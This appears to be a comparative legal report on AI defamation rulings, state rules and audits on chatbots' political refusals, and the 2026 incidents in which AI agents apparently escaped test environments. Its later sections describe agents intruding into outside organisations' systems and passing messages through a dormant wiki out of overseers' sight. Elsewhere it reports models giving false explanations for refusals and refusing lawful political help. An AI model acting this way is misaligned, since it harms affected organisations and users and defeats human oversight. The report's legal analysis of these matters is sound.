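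### Grok and Google in the German courts

German courts have moved much faster. On 6 August 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok replied to a user from its X account with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state money. Grok included Campact, a campaigning association, and claimed that a "high share" of its funding came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any federal money. On 23 September the Hamburg Regional Court banned the operator from repeating the claim, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG Hamburg, 2025).

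In context, the claim damaged Campact's reputation, so the operator had to support it. The operator was given the chance to respond but offered nothing on this point. The court held that AI authorship made no difference. It reasoned that users would give Grok's answers particular weight because Grok described them as based on facts, and that the operator had adopted the answers as its own by presenting them on its account. The reasoning is only a few short paragraphs long and the order is preliminary, so it does not show how the court would treat a developer that defended itself properly.

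Google defended itself in a Munich case over its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The summaries included claims that a publishing house was known for dubious practices and lured customers into unwanted subscriptions. The system had confused the publisher with unrelated companies. In May 2026, the court issued an injunction against most of the statements (LG München I, 2026).

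The judges first ruled out the newer European laws as a basis for the claim. The GDPR did not apply because the claimants were companies. The parts of the AI Act then in force only provided for complaints to a market surveillance authority, in addition to existing remedies. The judges therefore turned to the German Civil Code, which requires a person responsible for an infringement to stop it, whether or not they were at fault.

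Google argued that it merely displayed other people's content and, like a search engine, should have to act only after notice of an obvious violation. The court disagreed because the overview was in Google's own words and contained accusations that appeared on none of the linked pages. If Google had not been responsible, the publisher would have had nobody to sue. The court considered whether Google had a duty to check only after being notified, but did not need to decide because the publisher had complained by email and online form in February.

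Google also argued that users can follow the links and know that AI can be wrong. The court compared users to people who read only the front page of a newspaper, and found that the overview gave no sign of being unreliable. It added that the feature would lose much of its value if everybody had to check every link. The court gave free speech less weight than usual because the summary came from an algorithm rather than from anyone's conviction.

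### Proof, warnings and remedies

| Case | What was false | Who had to prove what | Effect of warnings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou | A university campus | The user: fault, loss and causation | Evidence of reasonable care | Claim dismissed |
| *Walters* | An accusation of embezzlement | The claimant: factual meaning, fault and damage | Helped defeat the claim | Judgment for OpenAI |
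| *Starbuck* | Sexual assaults and crimes | The claimant, later: actual malice | Not yet decided | Case continues |
| Holmen | The murder of two children | The company: compliance with the GDPR | An admission, according to noyb | Pending |
| Hamburg | State funding | The operator: truth | Not discussed | Preliminary ban |
| Munich | Fraudulent practices | Google: truth of damaging factual claims | Ability to check links no defence | Preliminary ban on most claims |

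The courts in Hangzhou and Georgia are very different institutions, but they reasoned in much the same way. Both refused to treat a chatbot's known tendency to make errors as fault in itself. They measured care against industry practice, counted warnings in the defendants' favor, and worried that liability would make chatbots too risky to offer. Neither claimant could show any harm, which probably explains part of the agreement.

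Much of the difference between the German results and the others comes from the remedy sought rather than from a stricter view of accuracy. Campact and the publisher asked the courts to stop a statement, while Liang and Walters sought damages. A German claimant seeking damages under the same Civil Code provision would also have to prove fault. Legal tradition still matters, because American courts are very reluctant to ban speech before a final ruling that it is false, so Walters could not easily have obtained the kind of order Campact got in seven weeks.

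Legal systems also differ on who must prove whether a statement is true, but not along the usual line between common law and civil law. Traditional common law, like German law, required the speaker to prove that a damaging statement was true. In 1986, the US Supreme Court relied on the First Amendment to shift the burden to the plaintiff for many matters of public concern.

The most important common factor may be whether the developer had been told about the false statement. Starbuck's case on malice rests mainly on his letters, and the Munich court faulted Google for not checking the overview after the publisher complained. A developer with a working complaints channel would be safer in both countries, regardless of its disclaimer.

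All five rulings come from trial courts, and only those in Hangzhou and Georgia clearly ended a dispute. None involved proven financial loss, but a pending American case could. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 because an AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive practices. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* reports that customers cancelled contracts and that the company wants more than $100 million.

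## Government rules on political answers and what models do

China prohibits several kinds of political content in public chatbots' answers. The US federal government sets political conditions only for the models it buys, and the EU has no official list of opinions that a model may or may not express. Researchers who tested the models found that Chinese ones refuse far more political requests about China, and that some American models refuse to criticise foreign rulers, although no American law requires them to.

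### China's "core socialist values" clause

Article 4 of China's 2023 Measures on generative AI requires services to uphold "core socialist values". Officially, these are twelve broad ideals, including prosperity, democracy, patriotism and the rule of law, and a company could hardly test a chatbot for them. But the article also lists prohibited content, and the first group of risks in the standard GB/T 45654-2025 follows that list closely. The table lists the eight items in CSET's translation and shows how European and American law treat a person who publishes similar material.

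| Chinese standard | EU and its member states | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Inciting subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system | Calls for peaceful change are lawful; inciting violence is generally a crime | Lawful unless intended and likely to cause imminent lawless action |
| Endangering national security or interests, or harming the national image | Criticism is lawful, though some countries punish insults to the state | Criticism is lawful |
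| Inciting separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability | Peaceful advocacy is generally lawful | Peaceful advocacy is lawful |
| Promoting terrorism or extremism | Inciting terrorism is a crime | Lawful short of incitement or support for a banned group |
| Promoting ethnic hatred | Publicly inciting hatred is a crime | Lawful short of incitement or threats |
| Promoting violence, obscenity or pornography | Most adult pornography is lawful | Most adult pornography is lawful; obscenity is not |
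| Spreading false and harmful information | No general ban | No general ban |
| Anything else the law prohibits | Other laws apply | Other laws apply |

The first three items protect the political order, and China differs most from the European Union and the United States on these. On terrorism and ethnic hatred, European law is closer to Chinese law than to American law. The phrase "harming the national image" is especially broad because true statements can harm an image. A chatbot that accurately summarised a report on forced labour might violate that rule.

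The standard gives the first group extra weight by requiring a company's keyword library to have at least 200 entries for each of these eight items, against 100 for each kind of discrimination. It also requires companies to bring answers closer to both scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception." Providers must set a limit on how often a user can enter illegal or unhealthy content before losing service.

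The government says the rules protect national security, the public interest and citizens' rights, the aims listed in Article 1 of the Measures. Abroad, it appeals to sovereignty, and its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' internal affairs. Other governments also worry about foreign propaganda, so the sovereignty argument has some force when applied to a foreign company's chatbot, but it has much less when a Chinese citizen wants a Chinese chatbot to help her criticise a local policy.

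Critics reply that governments have no right to suppress such criticism. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, cites the UN Human Rights Committee's view that laws penalising criticism of authority violate the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. The political scientists Pan and Xu also argue, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), that censorship harms the least informed users most. A student may ask about a banned subject because she does not know the answer, while an expert is often just testing the chatbot.

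### A purchasing rule in the United States

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which directs federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles.

The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be nonpartisan tools that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

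The order's examples include a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures, which few people would defend as history. But the order's description of DEI also covers "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which many social scientists study. If an analyst at the housing department asked a model why banks reject Black mortgage applicants at a higher rate than white applicants, an answer that cited research on systemic racism might satisfy the order's truth-seeking principle but violate its ideological neutrality principle.

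The budget office's guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), is milder. It restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must at least ask a vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. They can also ask about the system prompt, content filters and tests for political bias, such as pairs of prompts on opposite sides of an issue.

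It can also ask about any changes made to comply with the rules of a government other than the US federal government. As worded, this would cover changes made for California as well as for China or the EU.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. If a vendor breaks the contract and refuses to fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office renews it.

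The rest of the government moved slowly. The General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies, issued its AI contract clause around the end of September 2026 (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). A summer draft had required contractors to ensure that a model was "developed and monitored" under the principles, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. The Pentagon gave its own buyers guidance in October (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

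The order works through purchasing because a president can tell agencies what to buy, whereas a general duty on every developer would require an act of Congress and would have to comply with the First Amendment. In 2024 the Supreme Court stated, in a case about social media, that a government may not interfere with private speech to achieve what it considers a better ideological balance. The order itself says that federal officials should be "hesitant" to regulate how models work when private customers buy them.

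The government has more freedom to set conditions when it is a buyer, but only within limits. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require health organisations to adopt an official position against prostitution in return for funding, because the condition affected what they said outside the funded programme. A developer could make a similar argument if an agency demanded changes to the model the developer sells to everyone. The developer would have a weaker case if it could supply a separate federal version.

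Trump clearly hoped the order would have a wider effect. When he signed it, he encouraged all American companies to join in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Offering all customers one model is cheaper than offering two, so a federal contract could also affect the model the public gets. The administration used purchasing because of constitutional law and singled out DEI because of party politics.

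The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, predicts that the order will promote censorship, restrict access to information online and make AI less reliable. Hickok (2026), by contrast, thinks the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and barely scrutinises existing contracts. Her criticism fits the guidance better, since a vendor can meet its minimum requirements with documents that most large developers already publish. The Brennan Center's concern would become more serious if an agency started cancelling contracts over particular answers, because vendors would then have to guess which opinions officials disliked.

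### European law on political content

In Europe, most restrictions on political speech come from national criminal law. A 2008 EU decision requires member states to punish public incitement to racial hatred, and denial of genocide if it is likely to incite violence or hatred. Germany and France have stricter laws against Holocaust denial. In November 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been for disinfection, and Paris prosecutors added the statement to an existing investigation of X. In the United States, the First Amendment would protect a person who posted the same claim.

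Equality law regulates statements in particular settings, such as hiring. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an employer had discriminated by publicly announcing that he would not hire immigrants, even though no rejected applicant had come forward. A company whose recruitment chatbot said the same could probably not escape liability by blaming the software. The AI Act's protections against discrimination were partly a political choice. According to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024), the European Parliament insisted on adding fundamental rights to a product-safety law, against pressure from the Commission. These protections concern how AI systems treat people and do not prescribe what a chatbot says about immigration policy.

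The Digital Services Act comes closest to regulating political answers in general. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risks, including harm to "civic discourse and electoral processes". X therefore has to consider whether Grok might give voters the wrong election date. The law does not specify which party's views are correct, but "civic discourse" is vague. Republicans in Congress have accused the EU of using the law for censorship. A stand-alone chatbot without a search function would probably fall outside this duty.

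### Refusals, omissions and falsehoods

Pan and Xu asked nine models, four Chinese and five American, 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions came from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages, and Pan and Xu asked each question in 100 separate conversations. Most of the models dated from 2023, while DeepSeek and GPT-4o represented early 2025.

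When Pan and Xu asked their questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even excluding refusals.

When a model refuses to answer, users can tell that something is missing, but an omission is harder to notice. When asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model replied that the government manages the internet according to law and left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Another model falsely described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

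The evidence on false answers is weaker than the evidence on refusals. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models, but BaiChuan's and ChatGLM's rates were within the American range. Pan and Xu's measure also includes ordinary mistakes by models with little information about a subject, and answers that left out the key facts. The story about Liu could be deliberate misdirection or a hallucination.

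In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's centre for AI testing reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models used for comparison. The finding is consistent with Pan and Xu's result for DeepSeek. But the White House had told the centre to look for Communist Party talking points in Chinese models, and an American agency decided what counted as misleading. Independent replication would make the finding more convincing.

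Refusal rates depend heavily on the questions. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked answers on a wide range of social issues from July to September 2025. DeepSeek refused 2.5 percent of questions in English and 2.7 percent in Chinese, while GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent. DeepSeek's refusals were concentrated on subjects such as freedom of speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals. A user who never asked about Chinese politics might not notice any censorship. However, Pan and Xu found that DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because of a nearby inscription praising Mao.

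### The same request about different countries

A model that refuses many political questions may simply be cautious. To test this, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They set each one in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, changing only the city names and the word for the government, for a total of 216 prompts. They tested ten models, including four large ones from each country.

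| Developer | Request about China | Request about a foreign democracy | Request about an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% refused | 24.0% refused | 28.5% refused |
| American | 22.9% refused | 0.0% refused | 0.3% refused |

These figures are for requests in English. In one case, the Chinese model Kimi explained how to organise a petition in a Canadian city. It declined to give the same help for Chinese cities and directed the user to official channels.

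The Chinese models also refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests to express a view (60 percent against 33 percent). They refused 54 percent of requests to mobilise people even when the activity supported the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors often tolerated criticism but removed posts that could bring people together.

Still, the models refused 42 percent of requests that only criticised a government. But when Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of helping, three of the four correctly labelled 95 percent of the critical ones as not mobilising anyone. Companies may train models to refuse both critical and mobilising requests because the regulator can punish them more easily for a forbidden answer than for an unnecessary refusal. The standard does limit refusals, but it measures them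 on questions the company writes itself.

A broader comparison in the same paper was inconclusive and is much weaker evidence than the experiment that changed only the place names. The gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points larger for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests. But about 17 of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four would produce a difference at least as large, and the difference disappeared without GPT-4o and Gemini.

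In Chinese, 23 percent of the models' political answers avoided the task without openly refusing, for example by recommending official channels, compared with 2 percent in English. Counting only explicit refusals therefore made the difference between requests about China and requests about other countries look much smaller in Chinese than in English. Counting evasive answers as well widened the difference, though not to the English level. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a similar shift in models that interpret images. An audit that counts only refusals will therefore miss part of the censorship, especially in Chinese.

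### American models and foreign speech laws

In March 2026 the Oversight Board tested eight American models and two from DeepSeek. Working from Australia and in English, it asked each model for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places, including China and Thailand, enforce laws against criticising the authorities, while the other five, including the United States and Taiwan, do not. On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests about the restrictive places and 14 percent of requests about the others.

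| Model | Restrictive places | Permissive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59% refused | 16% refused |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% refused | 7% refused |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30% refused | 4% refused |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30% refused | 1% refused |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% refused | 0% refused |
| GPT-5.2 | 24% refused | 23% refused |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% refused | 0% refused |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% refused | 0% refused |

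Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping and produced all five about Donald Trump. It also refused 47.5 percent of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5 percent for the other four permissive places, perhaps because it associated Taiwan with disputes involving China.

The models' explanations were often false. Claude Sonnet 4 told one user that it did not create protest material about any political figure, "regardless of country", although it did so for others. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy, which did not apply to a user in Australia. The Board calls this "censorship-by-proxy", but it could not determine the cause.

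When the Board asked for opinions instead, the models refused 41 percent of the time for both groups of places. They were less likely to suggest protesting against restrictive governments, but usually because of the danger to the user rather than to support the government. That danger may also explain some of the caution about flyers, since a flyer could put a protester in Bangkok at risk, though it wouldn't explain refusing a user in Sydney, whom a refusal does little to protect.

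### Whether the law causes the answers

Pan and Xu's most direct evidence for the influence of Chinese regulation is timing. The version of ChatGLM they tested came out before the Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less often than the later Chinese models. This is only one model, and they note that its academic origins might also explain the result. The Chinese models also refused much less on 30 less sensitive questions, so general caution or weaker technology cannot explain the whole gap.

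Training data can slant a model's answers without any instruction from a regulator. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found more than three million Chinese-language documents matching state-influenced media in a public training dataset. The researchers then trained Meta's Llama 2 on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state. The retrained model gave a more favourable answer about China than the original almost 80 percent of the time. After training on 64,000 items, it described China as a democracy.

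Commercial American models show a similar slant. Osmonbekov reports that, when asked the same political questions in Chinese and English, Claude Opus gave the more favourable answer in Chinese 88 percent of the time and GPT-4o did so 84 percent of the time. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of censorship in every model it examined.

However, training data seem to explain slant better than refusal. If Chinese-language data were the main cause of refusals, the language of the question should matter more than the developer's country. But although all the models Pan and Xu tested refused more often in Chinese, the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger than the gap between languages.

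Company decisions matter as well. The same company makes Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash under the same laws, but one model refused 30 percent of the Board's requests about restrictive places and the other refused none. All six developers in the Board's audit tell users to obey local law. A model trained to discourage illegal activity might therefore refuse a request for a flyer about the Thai king even if its developer had never considered Thailand.

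The company that hosts a model can add its own filters. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a provider's platform as refusals, so some of their results may reflect software outside the model. A user who ran the model on her own computer would avoid those blocks, but not restrictions the model learned in training. Chinese consumer apps can be even stricter. For example, Pan and Xu saw Ernie Bot end a conversation and delete it from the user's history.

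The Board's results for DeepSeek come closer to showing how the model itself behaves. The Board used Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, mostly on servers in the United States, and switched off their optional filters. DeepSeek's models still refused about a third of requests about restrictive places, which suggests that the restrictions were trained into the models. China's Measures do not apply to services offered only abroad, but when a company trains one model for every market, users abroad get the restrictions too. Llama 4 Maverick refused the same 30 percent, although Meta had no duty to satisfy the Cyberspace Administration, so Chinese law may not explain all of DeepSeek's refusals.

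The audits by the Board, by Pan and Xu, and by Liu and colleagues did not include a European developer's model, so they cannot show whether EU law affects models' political answers. Company records would be better evidence than asking chatbots more questions. A vendor that fully answered the US budget office's optional question about foreign regulation would have to list the changes it had made to comply with Chinese or EU rules.

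## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had reached the public internet during tests and entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. OpenAI's agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases, each affecting a different organisation.

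Chinese, European and American documents on AI safety all discuss loss of control. These agents escaped before their models were released, so the incidents showed how much of that concern had become duties that apply before release.

### The Commission's questions

Officials said on 31 July that both companies had told the European Commission privately before going public, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. It first used them that month to ask leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

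On 9 October, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen described the requests to the AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Constantin reports that the requests covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. The Commission said it had called the meeting to discuss "incidents of loss of control", the difficulty of monitoring models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.

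Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had voluntarily supplied documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, by late November the office had also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what each company had changed since.

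Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. A fine could reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The Commission can also fine a company for supplying incomplete information, so it could penalise a misleading reply without proving that the tests broke the Act.

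In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to support every available step, up to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

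### Whether the research exemption applies

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before it is placed on the market or put into service. Whether the Commission can act on the incidents depends largely on the scope of that exclusion.

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that the Hugging Face case probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. The model was unreleased, the test was internal, and the Article 55 duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models on the market. He considers the gap structural because companies run their most demanding tests before release. He notes that aviation has no such gap, since independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

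The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, takes the opposite view. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, is on sale in Europe, so OpenAI has duties to secure it and report serious incidents. But OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. So the two sides are partly arguing about different models.

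Anthropic's cases are also mixed. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says they involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and that the earliest took place in April. For a model that went on sale, the answer may depend on whether the test came before or after its release in Europe.

One argument that the Act covers testing before release relies on the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, which the Code of Practice extends over a model's whole life, including development. This argument is good for a model the company eventually sells, but weaker for one that never leaves the laboratory, because the company may never become that model's "provider".

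*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), written before the incidents became public, distinguishes testing a model from deploying it internally, which means using it for the company's own work. Pistillo argues that the Act could cover internal deployment unless the model serves only scientific research, but that testing before such deployment is arguably exempt. On his reading, a test of a new model's hacking ability would fall outside the Act, but the same model could come under it once it started writing code for the company's engineers. Even then, the definition of "putting into service" refers to use "in the Union", which may not include use by engineers in San Francisco.

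The other argument relies on the last sentence of Article 2(8), under which the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent inside another company's network is certainly in real-world conditions, but an accident does not fit well with the Act's definition of such testing, which is a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data and check that it meets the rules.

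Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Treating them this way looks like the Commission's best approach, at least for OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the Code and sell models that are subject to it. The Commission could ask whether their assessments of those models considered the danger of testing them. It would find it harder to show that either company had to report an incident involving only an unreleased model.

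Legal tradition explains the gap well. European product-safety law generally starts to apply when a product goes on the market. If a lift injures an engineer at the factory, workplace safety rules apply, not the rules on lifts. This division works when an unfinished product can hurt only people nearby, but an AI agent under test can harm a company on another continent.

### When a company has to report

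In OpenAI's other incident of 2026, its agents used a dormant German-language wiki for two months to pass messages to one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found the posts. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, called it a case of misalignment, and has since filed an incident report with the Commission.

A Commission spokesman would not say when the report arrived. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and this incident happened in the spring. The Code sets deadlines according to the kind of harm, but, as The Next Web points out, nobody has shown that the agents on the wiki caused any. No deadline clearly applies when a model behaves in unintended ways but does no measurable damage.

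Deadlines that run from the discovery of an incident also depend on someone looking for it. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and identified all three incidents the next day. It told the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not noticed anything. If Anthropic had not reviewed its records, it would not have missed any deadline, and the victims might still not know.

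### Reporting duties and hacking law in the United States

California's SB 53 covers activity inside the laboratory more clearly than the AI Act does, because it regulates the developer rather than a product on the market and explicitly covers a company's own use of its models. Nobody was injured in the 2026 incidents, so the most relevant category of reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer. SB 53 exempts tests designed to provoke such deception. That exemption may not cover a test of hacking ability, but the state would still have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

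It would also have to show that the model was above the law's computation threshold, which most of the Claude models released in 2026 may not be. If either company reported to California, the public may not learn of it, because the act exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. The state's emergency office must publish anonymised totals each year from January 2027. New York's reporting duty was not yet in force when the incidents happened.

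The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal hacking law, punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. A prosecutor cannot charge a model, and the companies' staff apparently believed that the test environments were closed. Intent would be easier to argue against a company that repeated such a test after learning that its agents could get out. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day its review began.

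Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the intrusion before it knew whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Prosecutors do not need a victim's permission to bring charges, but his statement would help the defence.

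The act also lets victims sue, but it expressly bars claims for negligent software design. A company that blamed OpenAI for a badly built test environment would probably have to bring an ordinary negligence suit. It would not have to prove that anyone intended the intrusion, but it would have to prove a loss and persuade a court that a developer owes a duty of care to strangers on the internet. No published decision has settled whether developers of AI agents owe that duty.

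Criminal law in the EU and China also focuses on intent. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish intentional attacks on information systems, and Chinese law punishes negligence only where a statute provides for it. Lawmakers in all three jurisdictions wrote their hacking offences for human intruders, so an accidental intrusion by an AI agent is hard to prosecute in any of them.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

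Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026 and cited the Hugging Face incident as an example of the danger. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. California's vetoed SB 1047 included a similar requirement.

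Developers would have to report only a short list of events:

- at least 10 deaths
- at least $100 million in damage
- sabotage of an instruction to shut down
- a model hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring
- a loss of control

All of these count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could therefore have argued that it did not have to report the incident the sponsors were citing. The draft does not clearly cover that incident because it was written before the incident became public. It is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems and eight days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible.

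The exclusion exists because companies provoke bad behaviour in tests thousands of times, and a duty to report every instance would overwhelm officials with reports and might discourage testing. A better rule would probably depend on where the effects occur, so that companies would have to report a model that reached a real company but not one that attacked a simulated one. The same change would settle much of the dispute over Article 2(8).

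Until Congress passes such a bill, federal officials have to rely on other laws to stop a model. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June showed that export controls can force a company to take a model offline. But these controls are badly suited to a model that only American staff are testing on American computers, because nothing leaves the country until something goes wrong.

### Loss of control in China's framework

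Loss of control was an early concern in Chinese AI policy. In September 2024, TC260, the committee that also wrote the safety standard for chatbots, published version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework's ethical risks included the possibility of AI in future acquiring outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and trying to seize control from people.

Version 2.0 of the framework, from September 2025, gave loss of control much more prominence and made preventing it a governing principle, together with trustworthy use. The committee also proposed grading AI risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread.

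Version 3.0 of the framework came out on 14 September 2026, less than two months after OpenAI's disclosure. Xinhua's announcement, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), describes the update as a response to new trends and challenges and does not mention the American incidents. It commits the framework to AI that is *anquan kekong*, "safe and controllable".

That phrase is older than the worry about runaway AI. China's National Security Law of 2015 uses it for core technologies and important information systems. A major concern then was dependence on foreign suppliers. "Controllable" can therefore mean that a machine obeys its operator, or that China does not depend on anyone else for it. A European reader who took the phrase as a translation of "loss of control" would overestimate how much China and Europe agree.

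Officials' comments on version 3.0 suggest that both meanings are still in use. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes Wang Zhiwei, an official at the internet regulator's technical centre, who wanted better routine testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and weak safety filters. Another expert, Li Yangchun, described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators do spot checks. The framework also calls for emergency procedures that let a company detect, locate and deal with problems. These would be useful after an escape, but they are general measures for managing AI.

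None of the three versions is legally binding. The framework is not a statute, a ministerial measure or a national standard, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. It may influence later standards, because the same committee writes them, but its influence so far has been uneven. Loss of control became more prominent in the framework even as the committee dropped a clause on self-copying AI from the safety standard for chatbots.

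### The Opinions on intelligent agents

In May 2026 the Chinese authorities also issued Opinions on intelligent agents, the kind of system involved in the American incidents. Secondary accounts disagree about whether the Opinions are binding. In Chinese administration, "opinions" (*yijian*) are instructions or guidance from a higher body that lower officials are expected to follow. The English translation can mislead readers because it suggests a mere point of view.

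They are not legislation, though. Under the State Council's rules on drafting procedure, ministries normally call their binding rules "provisions" or "measures", as with the 2023 Measures on generative AI. A document below that rank cannot create a penalty under the Administrative Penalties Law, so a regulator that wanted to fine the developer of a badly controlled agent would have to find a breach of another law, such as the Cybersecurity Law.

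The Opinions could still have a considerable practical effect. Local officials may use them to decide which companies to inspect or which projects to fund, and TC260 may turn parts of them into standards, so a company might reasonably follow them. But as law, they are much closer to the White House's policy framework of March 2026 than to the AI Act, and treating them as legally equivalent to Article 55 of the Act would overstate China's controls on agents.

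### Before release, after an escape and stopping the model

| | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | No binding test for loss of control; the 2023 Measures exempt development without a public service | Providers must assess loss of control, but the Act's reach over unreleased models is disputed | California requires large developers to publish and follow a plan that covers internal use |
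| Reporting | Network operators report serious cybersecurity incidents on their own networks | Providers report serious incidents; the position of unreleased models is disputed | California requires reports of a few kinds of incident, most of them involving physical harm |
| Stopping a model | Regulators can suspend a public service | The Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the market | No general statute; the government used export controls in June 2026 |

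Since November 2025, China has required most network operators to report relatively serious incidents to the provincial internet regulator within four hours. But this rule mainly helps if the victim notices the intrusion. If a Chinese developer's agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital would have to report it, but the developer might have no clear duty to report unless its own systems were affected.

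In both China and the EU, the powers to stop a model are designed for services and products that people can already buy or use, not for models still being tested. Chinese officials could no doubt still summon a company's managers and tell them to end a test, and few would refuse. The European Commission has less informal influence over a company in California.

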